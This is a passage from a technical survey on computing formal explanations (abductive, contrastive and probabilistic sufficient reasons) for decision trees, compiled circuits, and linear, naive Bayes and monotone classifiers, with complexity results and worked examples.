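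If the instance belongs to the rarer class, it can have many CXps, and this method fails. Ordyniak and colleagues cover both cases with a general theorem. They turn the tree into a circuit with one "and" gate for each leaf of the rarer class. Deleting these $r$ gates leaves a circuit with no cycles, even ignoring the direction of the wires. For circuits this close to a tree, an algorithm can evaluate any fixed logical formula about them in fixed-parameter time, and they express "this set is an AXp" as such a formula. The theorem shows that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, but an implementer would want a more direct algorithm.

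### Explanations that hold with high probability

A probabilistic explanation, like the one for the tablet tree with $\delta = 0.8$, only has to preserve the prediction for a share $\delta$ of the matching inputs:

$$\frac{\big|\{\mathbf{z} \in \mathbb{F} : z_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in \mathcal{X},\ \kappa(\mathbf{z}) = c\}\big|}{\big|\{\mathbf{z} \in \mathbb{F} : z_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in \mathcal{X}\}\big|} \;\geq\; \delta .$$

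A set with this property is a *$\delta$-sufficient reason*, and $\delta = 1$ is the ordinary sufficiency check. For the all-ones instance of the two-pair tree, fixing only $y_1$ preserves class A for 7/8 of the matching inputs. A user who accepts $\delta = 0.85$ therefore needs one feature instead of two.

As in the tablet tree, fixing another feature can lower the share. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ along with $y_1 = 1$ reduces it from 7/8 to 3/4, because this excludes the inputs with $x_1 = 0$ and $y_1 = 1$, which always get A.

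Arenas and colleagues give an example in which deletion stops at the first step. The tree has three features and returns 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. With all three fixed at 1, the tree always returns 1. With any one or two fixed at 1, it returns 1 for half of the matching inputs, and with none fixed, it returns 1 for 5/8 of all inputs. For $\delta = 5/8$, the empty set is the only minimal explanation, but deletion never finds it because freeing any single feature lowers the proportion to 1/2, which is below $\delta$.

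Finding a smallest $\delta$-sufficient reason for a decision tree is NP-hard for every fixed $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds even a subset-minimal one, although finding an ordinary AXp takes a few passes over the tree.

The second proof starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph has $k$ vertices that are all connected to each other. The input to an intermediate problem is a formula whose conditions have two variables each and a partial assignment of truth values. The question is whether some assigned values can be removed without lowering the expected number of true conditions when coin tosses decide all unassigned variables. Arenas and colleagues build a tree for which the share of inputs in class 1 equals this expected number divided by the number of conditions. In this proof $\delta$ is part of the input, and they leave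 open whether the task is also hard for a fixed value such as 0.9.

Approximation doesn't rescue the probabilistic version. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish two kinds of predictions:

- At most $n^\varepsilon$ features guarantee the class with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
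- No set with fewer than $n - n^\varepsilon$ features guarantees it with probability even $\varepsilon$.

With 10,000 features and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the first kind has an explanation with ten features that holds for 75% of the matching inputs. For the second kind, no set of fewer than 9,990 features reaches 25%. These numbers only illustrate the gap, because the theorem is about large $n$. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary AXps, for which the greedy algorithm guarantees a logarithmic approximation factor.

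Kozachinskiy's proof pads a tree with extra features. Suppose it is hard to distinguish trees where fixing some features at 1 makes class 1 almost certain from trees where no such choice makes it even slightly likely. Kozachinskiy attaches a chain of tests below every leaf of class 0. The chain returns 1 if $m$ new features are all 1, with $m$ much larger than $n$, so the all-ones input now gets class 1. In the first kind of tree, a few of the old features explain this. In the second kind, the explanation has to rely on the chain, and each new feature left free halves the chance that all of them are 1, so nearly all $m$ must be fixed.

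To obtain the hard tree, the proof starts from a problem in which each condition requires exactly one of its variables to be true. It is NP-hard to distinguish cases where all the conditions can hold together from cases where at most half can. A tree that tests a randomly chosen condition turns this gap into only a small difference in probability. To widen the difference, the proof combines many copies of the tree, each with its own copy of the features, and requires a large enough share of them to return 1. But the combined tree has quasi-polynomial size, so the theorem has to assume that no quasi-polynomial algorithm solves satisfiability, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

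### Trees on which probabilistic explanations are feasible

Arenas and colleagues find two restrictions on decision trees that make explanations easier to compute. The first limits a tree's *split number*, which is the largest number of features tested both in the subtree rooted at any one node and elsewhere in the tree. If the split number is at most a constant, finding a smallest $\delta$-sufficient reason takes polynomial time. This includes finding a smallest AXp, which is the case $\delta = 1$.

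The algorithm is simplest when no feature occurs twice in the tree. For each node and each budget $s$, it computes the highest probability of the predicted class achievable by fixing at most $s$ features in the node's subtree. If the node's own feature is fixed, the algorithm uses only the result for the child on the instance's path, with budget $s - 1$. If the feature is free, it averages the two children's results under the best split of the budget between them.

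For the two-pair tree with a budget of one feature, fixing $x_1$ gives 3/4. Leaving $x_1$ free and fixing $y_1$ instead gives the average of 1 and 3/4, which is 7/8. When features recur, the algorithm also tries every combination of fixed and free shared features, so its running time grows exponentially with the split number.

The k-pair tree and the complete tree of depth six, which has 3,263,442 AXps, both have split number zero. A smallest AXp is easy to find for both, but listing every AXp is infeasible for large trees of either kind. But learned trees often test an important feature in many branches, so their split number may be large.

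The second restriction is monotonicity, meaning that raising a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the class from 1 to 0. Suppose the instance has class 1 and the current set of fixed features is not minimal, so some smaller subset of it also qualifies. If the set contains a feature with value 0, freeing that feature cannot lower the probability of class 1. If all the fixed features have value 1, freeing features can never raise the probability, so freeing one feature outside the smaller subset leaves the probability at least as high as freeing all of them. In both cases the set still qualifies after one feature is freed, so freeing features one at a time until none can be freed finds a minimal explanation.

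Finding a smallest one is still hard, because Barceló and colleagues' proof for $\delta = 1$ uses only a monotone tree. It is not known whether the problem is hard on monotone trees for each $\delta$ below 1. For trees without either restriction, Arenas and colleagues again use SAT solvers, but the formula must now add up the inputs at every leaf in binary, and its size grows to the order of $n^2|T| + nk$.

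All these probabilities assume that yes/no features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Real features rarely are, so an explanation that holds for 95% of all combinations might fail for most actual applicants. The hardness results carry over to more general distributions, but it is an open question whether the two restrictions still help in that setting.

### One prediction or the whole model

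Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, describe all these tasks with a *value function* $v$, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each set of features. An explanation is a minimal or smallest set with $v(\mathcal{X}) \geq \delta$. For a probabilistic explanation of one prediction, $v(\mathcal{X})$ is the share defined above. They compare it with a version for the whole model, which averages this share over all instances. This average measures how often the model gives the same class to two randomly drawn inputs that agree on $\mathcal{X}$.

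For the two-pair tree with uniformly random inputs, the values are:

| Fixed features | All-ones prediction | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| $x_1$ | 75% | 56.3% |
| $y_1$ | 87.5% | 65.6% |
| $x_1, y_1$ | 75% | 81.3% |

The value for the single prediction falls in the last row, but the value for the whole model keeps rising. Bassan and colleagues prove that the value for the whole model never falls when another feature is fixed, for every model and every distribution. They call this property *monotonicity*. For two classes, the proof groups the inputs by their values on $\mathcal{X}$. If a share $p$ of a group is in class A, two random members have the same class with probability $p^2 + (1 - p)^2$. Fixing another feature splits the group into parts whose shares average to $p$, and because squaring is convex, the average probability cannot fall.

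Deletion therefore works again. For a tree with independent features, a program can compute the whole-model value by going through all pairs of leaves, so finding a minimal explanation of the whole tree takes polynomial time. The corresponding task for one prediction is the one that Arenas and colleagues proved hard. (The pseudocode that Bassan and colleagues print stops as soon as one feature turns out to be necessary. It should continue until every remaining feature is.)

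However, a whole-model explanation can hold on average but fail for a particular input. Fixing $x_1$ and $y_1$ preserves the class in 81.3% of cases on average, but an input with $x_1 = 1$ and class B keeps its class in only a quarter of cases. A rejected applicant would learn little from such a set. Moving to whole-model explanations also doesn't make it feasible to list them all. For $\delta = 1$, there is a single minimal explanation, consisting of every feature that can affect the class, but for other values of $\delta$ there can be on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$.

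Approximating a smallest explanation depends on how the gain from fixing a feature changes as other features are fixed. In the table, fixing $x_1$ adds about 3 percentage points when nothing else is fixed and nearly 16 when $y_1$ is already fixed. A function is *supermodular* if these gains never shrink as more features are fixed, and *submodular* if they never grow. Bassan and colleagues show that with independent features, the whole-model value for sufficiency is supermodular. The contrastive value, which measures how often the class changes when the features in $\mathcal{X}$ are redrawn, is submodular. Neither property holds in general for a single prediction, even with uniformly random inputs.

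The greedy algorithm, which adds the most useful feature at each step, has a classic guarantee when the value is monotone and submodular. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset $D$, the contrastive explanation it finds is at most $O(\ln |D|)$ times the size of the smallest one. For sufficient explanations, the factor also depends on how steeply the gains grow as features are added. Bassan and colleagues state both guarantees even for neural networks and tree ensembles, although the smallest explanation of a single prediction by these models can't be approximated within any bounded factor unless P = NP. But both guarantees require independent features, which real datasets seldom have. Finding a whole-model explanation that is minimal, but not necessarily smallest, doesn't require independence, because monotonicity holds for any distribution.

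## Decision diagrams and compiled circuits

A decision tree has to repeat a group of tests wherever it needs them. A diagram can store the group once and lead several edges to it. Take the earlier classifier with $k$ pairs of features, which returns A if both features of at least one pair are 1:

$$(x_1 \wedge y_1) \vee \dots \vee (x_k \wedge y_k) .$$

An ordered diagram tests $x_1$, and then $y_1$ if $x_1 = 1$. If both are 1, it returns A. If either is 0, the first pair no longer matters, so both 0-edges lead to the same test of $x_2$. The diagram has $2k$ test nodes and two leaves.

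Every decision tree for this function has at least $2^k$ leaves, because the all-ones instance has $2^k$ CXps and an instance never has more CXps than the tree has leaves predicting other classes. For $k = 20$, the diagram has 42 nodes, while the smallest tree has more than a million leaves.

The reduction in size depends on the order of the tests. If the diagram tests every $x$ feature before any $y$ feature, each of the $2^k$ combinations of $x$ values leaves a different function of the $y$ features, so no two combinations can lead to the same node. With $k = 20$, a diagram with this order has about two million nodes.

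### Ordered, free and multi-valued diagrams

In a *free* binary decision diagram (FBDD), each path can test features in its own order, as long as it tests no feature twice. An FBDD can therefore be exponentially smaller than an OBDD. For example, suppose the features form an $n \times n$ grid, plus one more feature $z$. If $z = 0$, the class is A when some row is all 1s, and if $z = 1$, it is A when some column is all 1s. An FBDD can test $z$ first, then go row by row if $z = 0$ and column by column if $z = 1$, which takes about $2n^2$ nodes.

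An ordered diagram must use the same order for both sides. Whatever the order, when half of the grid has been tested, at least a quarter of the rows or at least a quarter of the columns are partly tested. Each of these either already contains a 0 or can still become all 1s, and the diagram needs a separate node for every combination, so it has at least $2^{n/4}$ nodes.

*Multi-valued* diagrams (OMDDs) are ordered diagrams whose features can have more than two values. Huang and colleagues give an example with three features and three classes. Its root tests the only three-valued feature, but for the instance they explain, another feature is an AXp by itself. Paths in all these diagrams are consistent, so the search on an explanation graph finds one AXp or CXp in polynomial time.

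### Circuits

Circuits are more general than diagrams because a node need not test a feature. In *negation normal form* (NNF), the leaves of a circuit are features, negated features or constants, and the inner nodes are "and" and "or". Any propositional formula can take this form, so by itself it makes nothing easier. Two restrictions do:

- A circuit is *decomposable* if the branches of each "and" node have no features in common.
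- It is *deterministic* if no input makes two branches of the same "or" node true.

In a decomposable circuit, the branches of an "and" node share no features, so the node can be true exactly when each branch can. The formula $x \wedge \neg x$ is not decomposable because both branches use $x$. Each branch can be true, but they can't be true together, so checking them separately gives the wrong answer.

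Determinism lets us count the inputs that make a disjunction true by adding the counts for its branches. The formula $x \vee y$ is not deterministic, because $x = y = 1$ makes both branches true. Each branch is true for two of the four inputs, so adding the counts gives four instead of the correct three. The equivalent formula $x \vee (\neg x \wedge y)$ is deterministic, and its branches are true for two inputs and one input, which add up to three.

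A decomposable circuit is a *DNNF*, and one that is also deterministic is a *d-DNNF*. Every free diagram can be converted to a d-DNNF of about the same size by replacing each test of a feature $x$ with $(x \wedge \alpha) \vee (\neg x \wedge \beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the circuits for the test's two edges. The result is deterministic because the two branches exclude each other. It is decomposable because no path in a free diagram tests a feature twice, so neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ contains $x$.

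A *sentential decision diagram* (SDD) is a d-DNNF that branches on conditions over several features instead of on a single feature. Its nodes have the form $(p_1 \wedge s_1) \vee \dots \vee (p_n \wedge s_n)$, where exactly one of the conditions $p_i$ holds for any input. For two pairs of features, the conditions can be $x_1 \wedge y_1$ and $\neg(x_1 \wedge y_1)$. If the first holds, the class is A; if the second holds, only $x_2 \wedge y_2$ remains to be checked. A fixed binary tree over the features, the *vtree*, determines which features belong to the conditions $p_i$ and which to the formulas $s_i$, much as the feature order does in an OBDD.

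### The operations that an explanation needs

Darwiche and Marquis compare such representations by their size and by the operations that take polynomial time on them. Four operations matter most for explanations. *Conditioning* fixes some features at given values. A *consistency* test checks whether the circuit is true for at least one input, and a *validity* test checks whether it is true for every input. *Model counting* computes the number of inputs for which it is true.

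| Representation | Consistency | Validity | Model counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| any formula | NP-complete | coNP-complete | #P-hard |
| DNNF | polynomial | coNP-complete | #P-hard |
| d-DNNF, SDD, FBDD, OBDD | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

(*#P-hard* means at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary formula. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that counting becomes this hard if one gives up either decomposability or determinism.)

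The row for DNNF explains the earlier asymmetry for formulas in disjunctive normal form. Such a formula is a DNNF, since no feature needs to appear more than once in any of its "ands". Explaining a "false" output requires only a consistency test, while explaining a "true" output requires a validity test.

In *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers*, Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022) prove that finding one AXp or one CXp takes polynomial time in any representation that supports conditioning, consistency checks and validity checks in polynomial time. The representations they list include OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs, as well as less graph-like ones, such as the complete list of a function's prime implicants.

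### One AXp and one CXp of a d-DNNF prediction

Their running example is a circuit over four features:

$$\big((x_1 \wedge x_4) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_4)\big) \wedge \big(x_3 \vee (\neg x_3 \wedge x_2)\big) .$$

The left half uses only $x_1$ and $x_4$, and the right half uses only $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the circuit is decomposable. It is also deterministic, because $x_1$ separates the branches on the left and $x_3$ separates those on the right. The function simplifies to $x_4 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$.

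The instance whose features are all 0 has class 0, so a set of fixed features is sufficient if the conditioned circuit is inconsistent. The deletion loop can free $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, because $x_4 = 0$ keeps the left half at 0. Freeing $x_4$ too would let the circuit become 1, so the AXp is $\{x_4\}$. The loop for a CXp starts with every feature free and fixes features at 0 as long as the circuit can still become 1. It can fix $x_1$ and $x_2$, but also fixing $x_3$ would make the right half 0, and fixing $x_4$ would make the left half 0, so the CXp is $\{x_3, x_4\}$.

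For an instance of class 1, the conditioned circuit has to be valid. A program can test this by counting from the leaves upward. It adds the counts at an "or" node and multiplies them at an "and" node. A branch that doesn't mention some free feature of its "or" node counts double for each such feature. The circuit is valid if the count equals the number of combinations of the free features. For the all-ones instance, deletion runs as follows:

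| Free features | Left half true | Right half true | Whole circuit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | leave $x_1$ free |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | leave $x_2$ free |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 8 | fix $x_3$ again |
| $x_1, x_2, x_4$ | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 | fix $x_4$ again |

The AXp is $\{x_3, x_4\}$. Each check takes one pass over the circuit, so checking $m$ features takes $m$ passes. The MARCO-style algorithm also works on circuits.

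Huang and colleagues extend the result to classifiers that have a separate circuit for each class. If every input makes exactly one circuit true, fixing a set of features guarantees class $c$ when it makes the circuits of all other classes inconsistent. Checking this requires no validity tests, so DNNFs are enough. For example, a bank that has one formula in disjunctive normal form for approvals and another for refusals could explain both decisions in polynomial time. It would first have to check that every application satisfies exactly one of the formulas, which is a problem in coNP.

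The counts in the table also show how likely the prediction is to hold when only some features are fixed. Fixing only $x_4$ preserves class 1 for 6 of 8 inputs, so $\{x_4\}$ is a probabilistic explanation for $\delta = 0.75$. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* shows that conditioning and counting are enough to find, in polynomial time, a set of features that preserves the prediction for at least a share $\delta$ of inputs, but would fall below $\delta$ if any single feature were dropped.

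It also claims the converse, that a representation with fast conditioning must allow fast counting if such sets are easy to find. The empty set qualifies for $\delta$ exactly when the circuit is true for at least $\delta 2^m$ inputs, so the proof gets the exact count by testing the empty set in a binary search on $\delta$. But an algorithm that finds some qualifying set may not provide this test, because it could return a set other than the empty one, as deletion does on the three-feature tree of Arenas and colleagues.

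### Circuits with extra variables

The circuits so far have variables only for the classifier's features. *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020) also allows variables for the classes and for intermediate results, which makes a random forest easy to write down. For each tree and class, one variable is true if the input reaches a leaf of that tree with that class. For each class, another variable is true if enough trees vote for that class.

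In their example, three decision trees classify fruit by whether it is sweet, green and round, and the forest assigns any class that gets at least two votes. A leaf can carry more than one class, so the forest can assign more than one. It classifies a fruit with none of the three properties as both a grapefruit and a banana, and assigns no class to a fruit with all three.

Obtaining a circuit over the features alone requires *forgetting* the other variables. Forgetting a variable $u$ means replacing the circuit with "the circuit with $u = 0$, or the circuit with $u = 1$". An input can make both branches true, so the result may not be deterministic. Audemard and colleagues' condition for finding one AXp in polynomial time requires forgetting, conditioning and a fast test of whether given values guarantee that the circuit is true. Huang and colleagues point out that most representations of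 interest don't meet this condition. OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs each lack at least one of the three operations.

Some questions about the whole model can be answered with fewer operations. Audemard and colleagues show that conditioning and counting are enough to find how many inputs get several classes and how many get none. In the fruit example, one of the eight inputs gets several classes and one gets none. Forgetting is unnecessary because the features determine all the other variables, so each input is counted exactly once.

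The sufficiency check can use the same fact. It fixes the given features, sets the variable for the predicted class to 1 and those for all other classes to 0, and counts the models. The given features are sufficient if the count is $2^f$, where $f$ is the number of free features. So a d-DNNF with extra variables is enough to find one AXp in polynomial time, even without forgetting.

### What diagrams lose compared with trees

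A tree keeps the list of CXps short because only one path leads to each leaf, whereas many paths in a diagram can lead to the same leaf. In the diagram for the $k$ pairs, a path can pass pair $i$ with $x_i = 0$, or with $x_i = 1$ and $y_i = 0$, so $2^k$ paths lead to the only B leaf. For the all-ones instance, each of these paths gives a different CXp, while the only AXps are the $k$ pairs.

Listing the CXps therefore no longer takes polynomial time, and methods that start from that list stop being practical. On trees, these include dualization, the greedy approximation of a smallest AXp and the polynomial test for feature membership, a question that *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) studies for d-DNNFs. (De Colnet and Marquis's method for listing all prime implicants still works.)

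A smallest CXp can still be found in polynomial time on a free diagram by computing a shortest path. Each edge has length 0 if it agrees with the instance and length 1 if it doesn't. On a shortest path from the root to a leaf of another class, the features tested on the length-1 edges form a smallest CXp. Each changed feature is counted only once because no path in a free diagram tests a feature twice.

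For a d-DNNF, one can count the true inputs separately for each number of features that differ from the instance. In the four-feature example, four inputs differ from the all-ones instance in exactly one feature, and three of them get class 1. The fourth gets class 0, so the smallest CXp contains only $x_4$.

Finding a smallest AXp is as hard on all these representations as it is on trees. It is NP-hard even for trees whose paths all test the features in the same order. Merging the equal parts of such a tree gives an OBDD that is no larger, so the problem is also NP-hard for OBDDs, free diagrams and d-DNNFs. It is still in NP, because checking sufficiency takes polynomial time.

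Approximation is affected more. A greedy algorithm can still work on a d-DNNF without a list of CXps by counting the inputs of the other class and always fixing the feature that excludes the most of them. Its result is at most $1 + \ln N$ times as large as a smallest AXp, where $N$ is the number of those inputs. But $N$ can be close to $2^n$ for $n$ features, which makes the factor about $0.7n$. Fixing every feature already gives a result at most $n$ times as large as a smallest AXp, so the greedy guarantee is then only slightly better.

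### The cost of compilation

Few people train circuits directly. Most train another model and *compile* it, that is, translate it into a diagram or circuit that computes the same function. The compiled version therefore has exactly the same explanations. The model has to be compiled only once, and every check after that is fast.

Shih and colleagues did this for Bayesian networks, then compiled the resulting diagram into a second one that represents all its explanations. *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the d-DNNF paper, notes that this takes exponential time in the worst case.

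In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) compile neural networks whose neurons have binary inputs and outputs into OBDDs and SDDs, and apply the method to handwritten digits. They can also compute a network's expected robustness from its compiled form, which depends on how many features of an input must change before its class changes. Their more efficient method compiles a single neuron in *pseudo-polynomial* time, which is polynomial in the size of the numbers involved but not in their number of digits.

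A neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so two partial inputs with the same running total can share a node. With 50 features and whole-number weights from 0 to 10, there are at most 501 possible totals after each test, so the diagram needs at most about 25,000 nodes. Adding ten binary digits to each weight raises this bound about a thousandfold.

Several neurons together are much harder to compile. A diagram that keeps a running total for each of ten such neurons could need $501^{10}$ nodes per level, or about $10^{27}$. The actual number may be far smaller, because many combinations of totals never occur or lead to the same function, but no general bound guarantees this.

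Random forests in general cannot be compiled efficiently into deterministic and decomposable circuits unless P = NP. Forests can encode satisfiability, as shown earlier, and a consistency test on the compiled circuit would decide it in polynomial time. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless lists random forests among the models that can be compiled efficiently into such circuits.

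The size of the compiled circuit is also a problem, even if a slow compilation is acceptable because it happens only once. The same encoding can be used to build a forest with one tree for every possible condition on three of $n$ variables, where each tree has an extra feature that switches its condition off. Fixing the values of these extra features can turn this one forest into any 3SAT formula over the $n$ variables. If forests of this kind always had DNNFs of polynomial size, a single circuit for each $n$ could be used to decide in polynomial time whether any such formula is satisfiable, which most complexity theorists consider almost as unlikely as P = NP.

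The measured sizes are small, but they come from easy cases. Huang and colleagues trained decision trees on 11 data sets with yes/no features, turned each tree into a d-DNNF and an SDD, and listed all AXps and CXps of the tested instances.

| Data set | Features | d-DNNF nodes | SDD nodes | Longest time, d-DNNF (seconds) | Longest time, SDD (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity5+5 | 10 | 484 | 96 | 0.193 | 0.009 |
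| spect | 22 | 108 | 55 | 0.105 | 0.016 |
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 107 | 34 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| dbworld-bodies | 4,702 | 22 | 21 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The SDDs were faster on every data set. One reason is that the software keeps them in a *canonical* form, in which equivalent functions have the same diagram. A function that is always true or always false then shrinks to a single node, so testing for it takes constant time. (Most of the work moves to conditioning, after which the software has to restore the canonical form.)

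The trees in this experiment tested each feature at most once per path, so rewriting them as d-DNNFs was trivial. They could also be explained in polynomial time without compilation. The experiment supports the claim that explaining a small circuit is fast, but provides no evidence about compiling models that are hard to explain. The OBDDs in the explanation-graph experiment, which had 6 to 284 nodes, provide little stronger evidence about this. In that earlier paper, Huang and colleagues expect compilation to a canonical form to scale less well than direct methods when a user wants only a few explanations.

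In *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, De Colnet and Marquis (2023) study which translations between decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and logical representations take polynomial time or polynomial space. If models of type S can be translated into type T in polynomial time, any fast explanation method for T also works for S, and any explanation task that is hard for S is also hard for T.

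The majority function shows how much the size of a compiled classifier can depend on the target representation. A forest can decide whether most of 21 features are 1 with 21 trees that test one feature each. A decision tree needs at least 352,716 leaves, one for every input with exactly 11 ones, because a path to class 1 must test all 11 of those features. An OBDD needs only 121 test nodes, because it only has to track the number of ones among the features tested so far.

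## Linear, additive and monotone classifiers

The majority function on 21 features needs no compilation because it is a *linear classifier*, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold. The sum is lowest when each free feature takes its worst value. That value doesn't depend on the other features, so checking sufficiency only requires computing one sum. Additive models replace each weight with a curve and keep this property. Monotone classifiers need not compute a sum, but their worst cases also occur when every free feature is at one end of its range.

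### Linear classifiers

A classifier with four yes/no features, weighted 5, 3, 2 and 1, accepts if the weighted sum is at least 6. We name each feature by its weight, so $\{5, 3\}$ means the first two. The all-ones instance has the sum 11, which is 5 above the threshold, and this difference is the *slack*. The *drop* of a feature is the most that freeing it can lower the sum, which here is its weight. A set of features is sufficient if the drops of all the other features add up to at most the slack.

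A smallest AXp can be found by sorting the features by drop and fixing those with the largest drops until the remaining drops fit within the slack. Fixing the feature with drop 5 leaves drops that add up to 6, which is too much. Also fixing the one with drop 3 leaves a total of 3, which fits, so $\{5, 3\}$ is a smallest AXp. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, prove that this method always works. If a sufficient set leaves out a feature with a larger drop than one of its members, swapping the two keeps the set sufficient. Repeated swaps turn any smallest AXp into the set found by sorting.

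The instance has four AXps: $\{5, 3\}$, $\{5, 2\}$, $\{5, 1\}$ and $\{3, 2, 1\}$. Deletion returns $\{3, 2, 1\}$ if it starts with the feature of weight 5. A set is a weak CXp if its drops add up to more than the slack, so freeing the features with the largest drops first gives a smallest CXp.

The task resembles the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but it is easier because each feature adds one to the size of the explanation. If some features carried a larger penalty than others, say because a user finds them hard to understand, finding the explanation with the smallest total penalty would be a knapsack problem.

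For a numeric feature with weight $w_i$, value $v_i$ and range from $\lambda_i$ to $\mu_i$, the drop is

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} w_i\,(v_i - \lambda_i) & \text{if } w_i > 0, \\ |w_i|\,(\mu_i - v_i) & \text{if } w_i < 0. \end{cases}$$

With a monotone classifier, moving a feature in the favourable direction never worsens the outcome, so an explanation can use a bound instead of an exact value. For example, "income of at least 40,000" guarantees the same approval as "income of exactly 40,000" and covers more applicants.

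Sorting works only when there are two classes. With more, each class has its own weighted sum and the largest sum wins, so a feature can have a large drop against one rival and none against another. The check is still fast, because a program can test each rival separately. But finding a smallest AXp becomes NP-hard, by a reduction from the hitting set problem. Given a collection of sets of features, let class 0 always score 0, and let the rival class for each set $S$ score $\tfrac12$ minus the number of features in $S$ that are 1. For the all-ones instance, a rival can win only if every feature in its set is free, so the AXps are the minimal hitting sets of the collection.

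### Listing with polynomial delay

For two classes, sorting also makes it possible to list all AXps with polynomial delay. The algorithm of Marques-Silva and colleagues goes through the features from the largest drop to the smallest and branches on whether to fix or free each one. Two rules control the search:

- If the fixed features are already sufficient, it reports them as an AXp and goes no further on that branch.
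- If even fixing every remaining feature would not be enough, it skips the branch.

In the example, the drops of the fixed features have to add up to at least 6:

| Decisions so far | Fixed drops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fix 5, fix 3 | 8 | AXp $\{5, 3\}$ |
| fix 5, free 3, fix 2 | 7 | AXp $\{5, 2\}$ |
| fix 5, free 3, free 2, fix 1 | 6 | AXp $\{5, 1\}$ |
| free 5, fix 3, fix 2, fix 1 | 6 | AXp $\{3, 2, 1\}$ |

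Every reported set is minimal. The last feature added has the smallest drop in the set, and the set was insufficient without it, so it would also be insufficient without a feature with a larger drop. With the opposite order, the search could fix 1, 2 and 5 and report a set from which 1 or 2 could be removed. The second rule ensures that every branch the search enters leads to an AXp, so after the initial sort, the time to find the next AXp is at most linear in the number of features.

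The full list of AXps can still be too long to print. The all-ones instance of the majority function on 21 features has 352,716 AXps, one for each set of 11 features.

### Naive Bayes classifiers

A *naive Bayes classifier* multiplies the prior probability of each class by the probabilities of the feature values given that class, and picks the class with the largest product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. With two classes, the difference between the two sums is a constant plus one term per feature, which makes the classifier linear.

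In an example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, a classifier guesses whether a radio listener is young or older from which of four stations the listener likes. Only 10% of listeners are young. This listener likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4:

| Station | Answer | Probability if young | Probability if older | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | likes it | 0.95 | 0.03 | 6.42 |
| 2 | doesn't | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.89 |
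| 3 | likes it | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 4 | doesn't | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.48 |

The product for "young" is about 12.6 times as large as the one for "older", so the classifier picks "young" with a slack of $\ln 12.6 \approx 2.53$. (The paper gives 2.56 because it adds rounded logarithms.) Liking station 3 is evidence for "older", so changing that answer could only strengthen the prediction, and its drop is zero. The drops for stations 3 and 4 together fit within the slack, but the drop for station 1 or station 2 alone exceeds it, so the only AXp consists of stations 1 and 2.

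Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 data sets and listed up to a million AXps for each of 94,174 instances. On average, they found about 29,200 AXps per instance in 0.23 seconds, and no instance took more than 12 seconds. They compared this with the compilation approach of Shih and colleagues, whose software needs yes/no features, so they converted the data and retrained the classifiers. The software compiled only nine of the 37 classifiers within limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. For those nine, listing the AXps from the compiled diagrams took 4 to 20 times as long, not counting compilation time.

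### Monotone classifiers

A classifier is *monotone* if its classes have an order and raising a feature never lowers the class. (If raising a feature never raises the class, its scale can be reversed.) Checking whether the fixed features guarantee the predicted class then takes two evaluations, one with all free features at their lowest values and one with all of them at their highest. Every input that agrees with the instance on the fixed features lies between these two, so if both get the predicted class, every such input does.

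The check uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works for a monotone neural network or tree ensemble as well as for a formula. Finding one AXp or CXp takes about $2n$ evaluations of the classifier, where $n$ is the number of features.

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, illustrate this with a grading rule. A student has marks from 0 to 10 for a quiz, an exam, homework and an optional project. The score is either $0.3 \times \text{quiz} + 0.6 \times \text{exam} + 0.1 \times \text{homework}$ or the project mark, whichever is higher. An A requires a score of 9, a B requires 7, a C 5, a D 4 and an E 2. A student with 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and no project scores 9.5 and gets an A. Deletion runs as follows:

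| Free marks | Score at the lowest values | Score at the highest values | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiz | 6.5 (C) | 9.5 (A) | fix the quiz again |
| exam | 3.5 (E) | 9.5 (A) | fix the exam again |
| homework | 9 (A) | 10 (A) | leave homework free |
| homework, project | 9 (A) | 10 (A) | leave the project free |

The AXp consists of the quiz and the exam, which together give exactly the 9 points needed for an A. The loop for a CXp starts with all four marks free, so the grade can be anything from F to A. It can fix the quiz at 10, since the exam can still bring the score down to 3. Fixing the exam too would guarantee an A, so the exam stays free. The grade can still change after the homework and the project are fixed, so the CXp is the exam alone.

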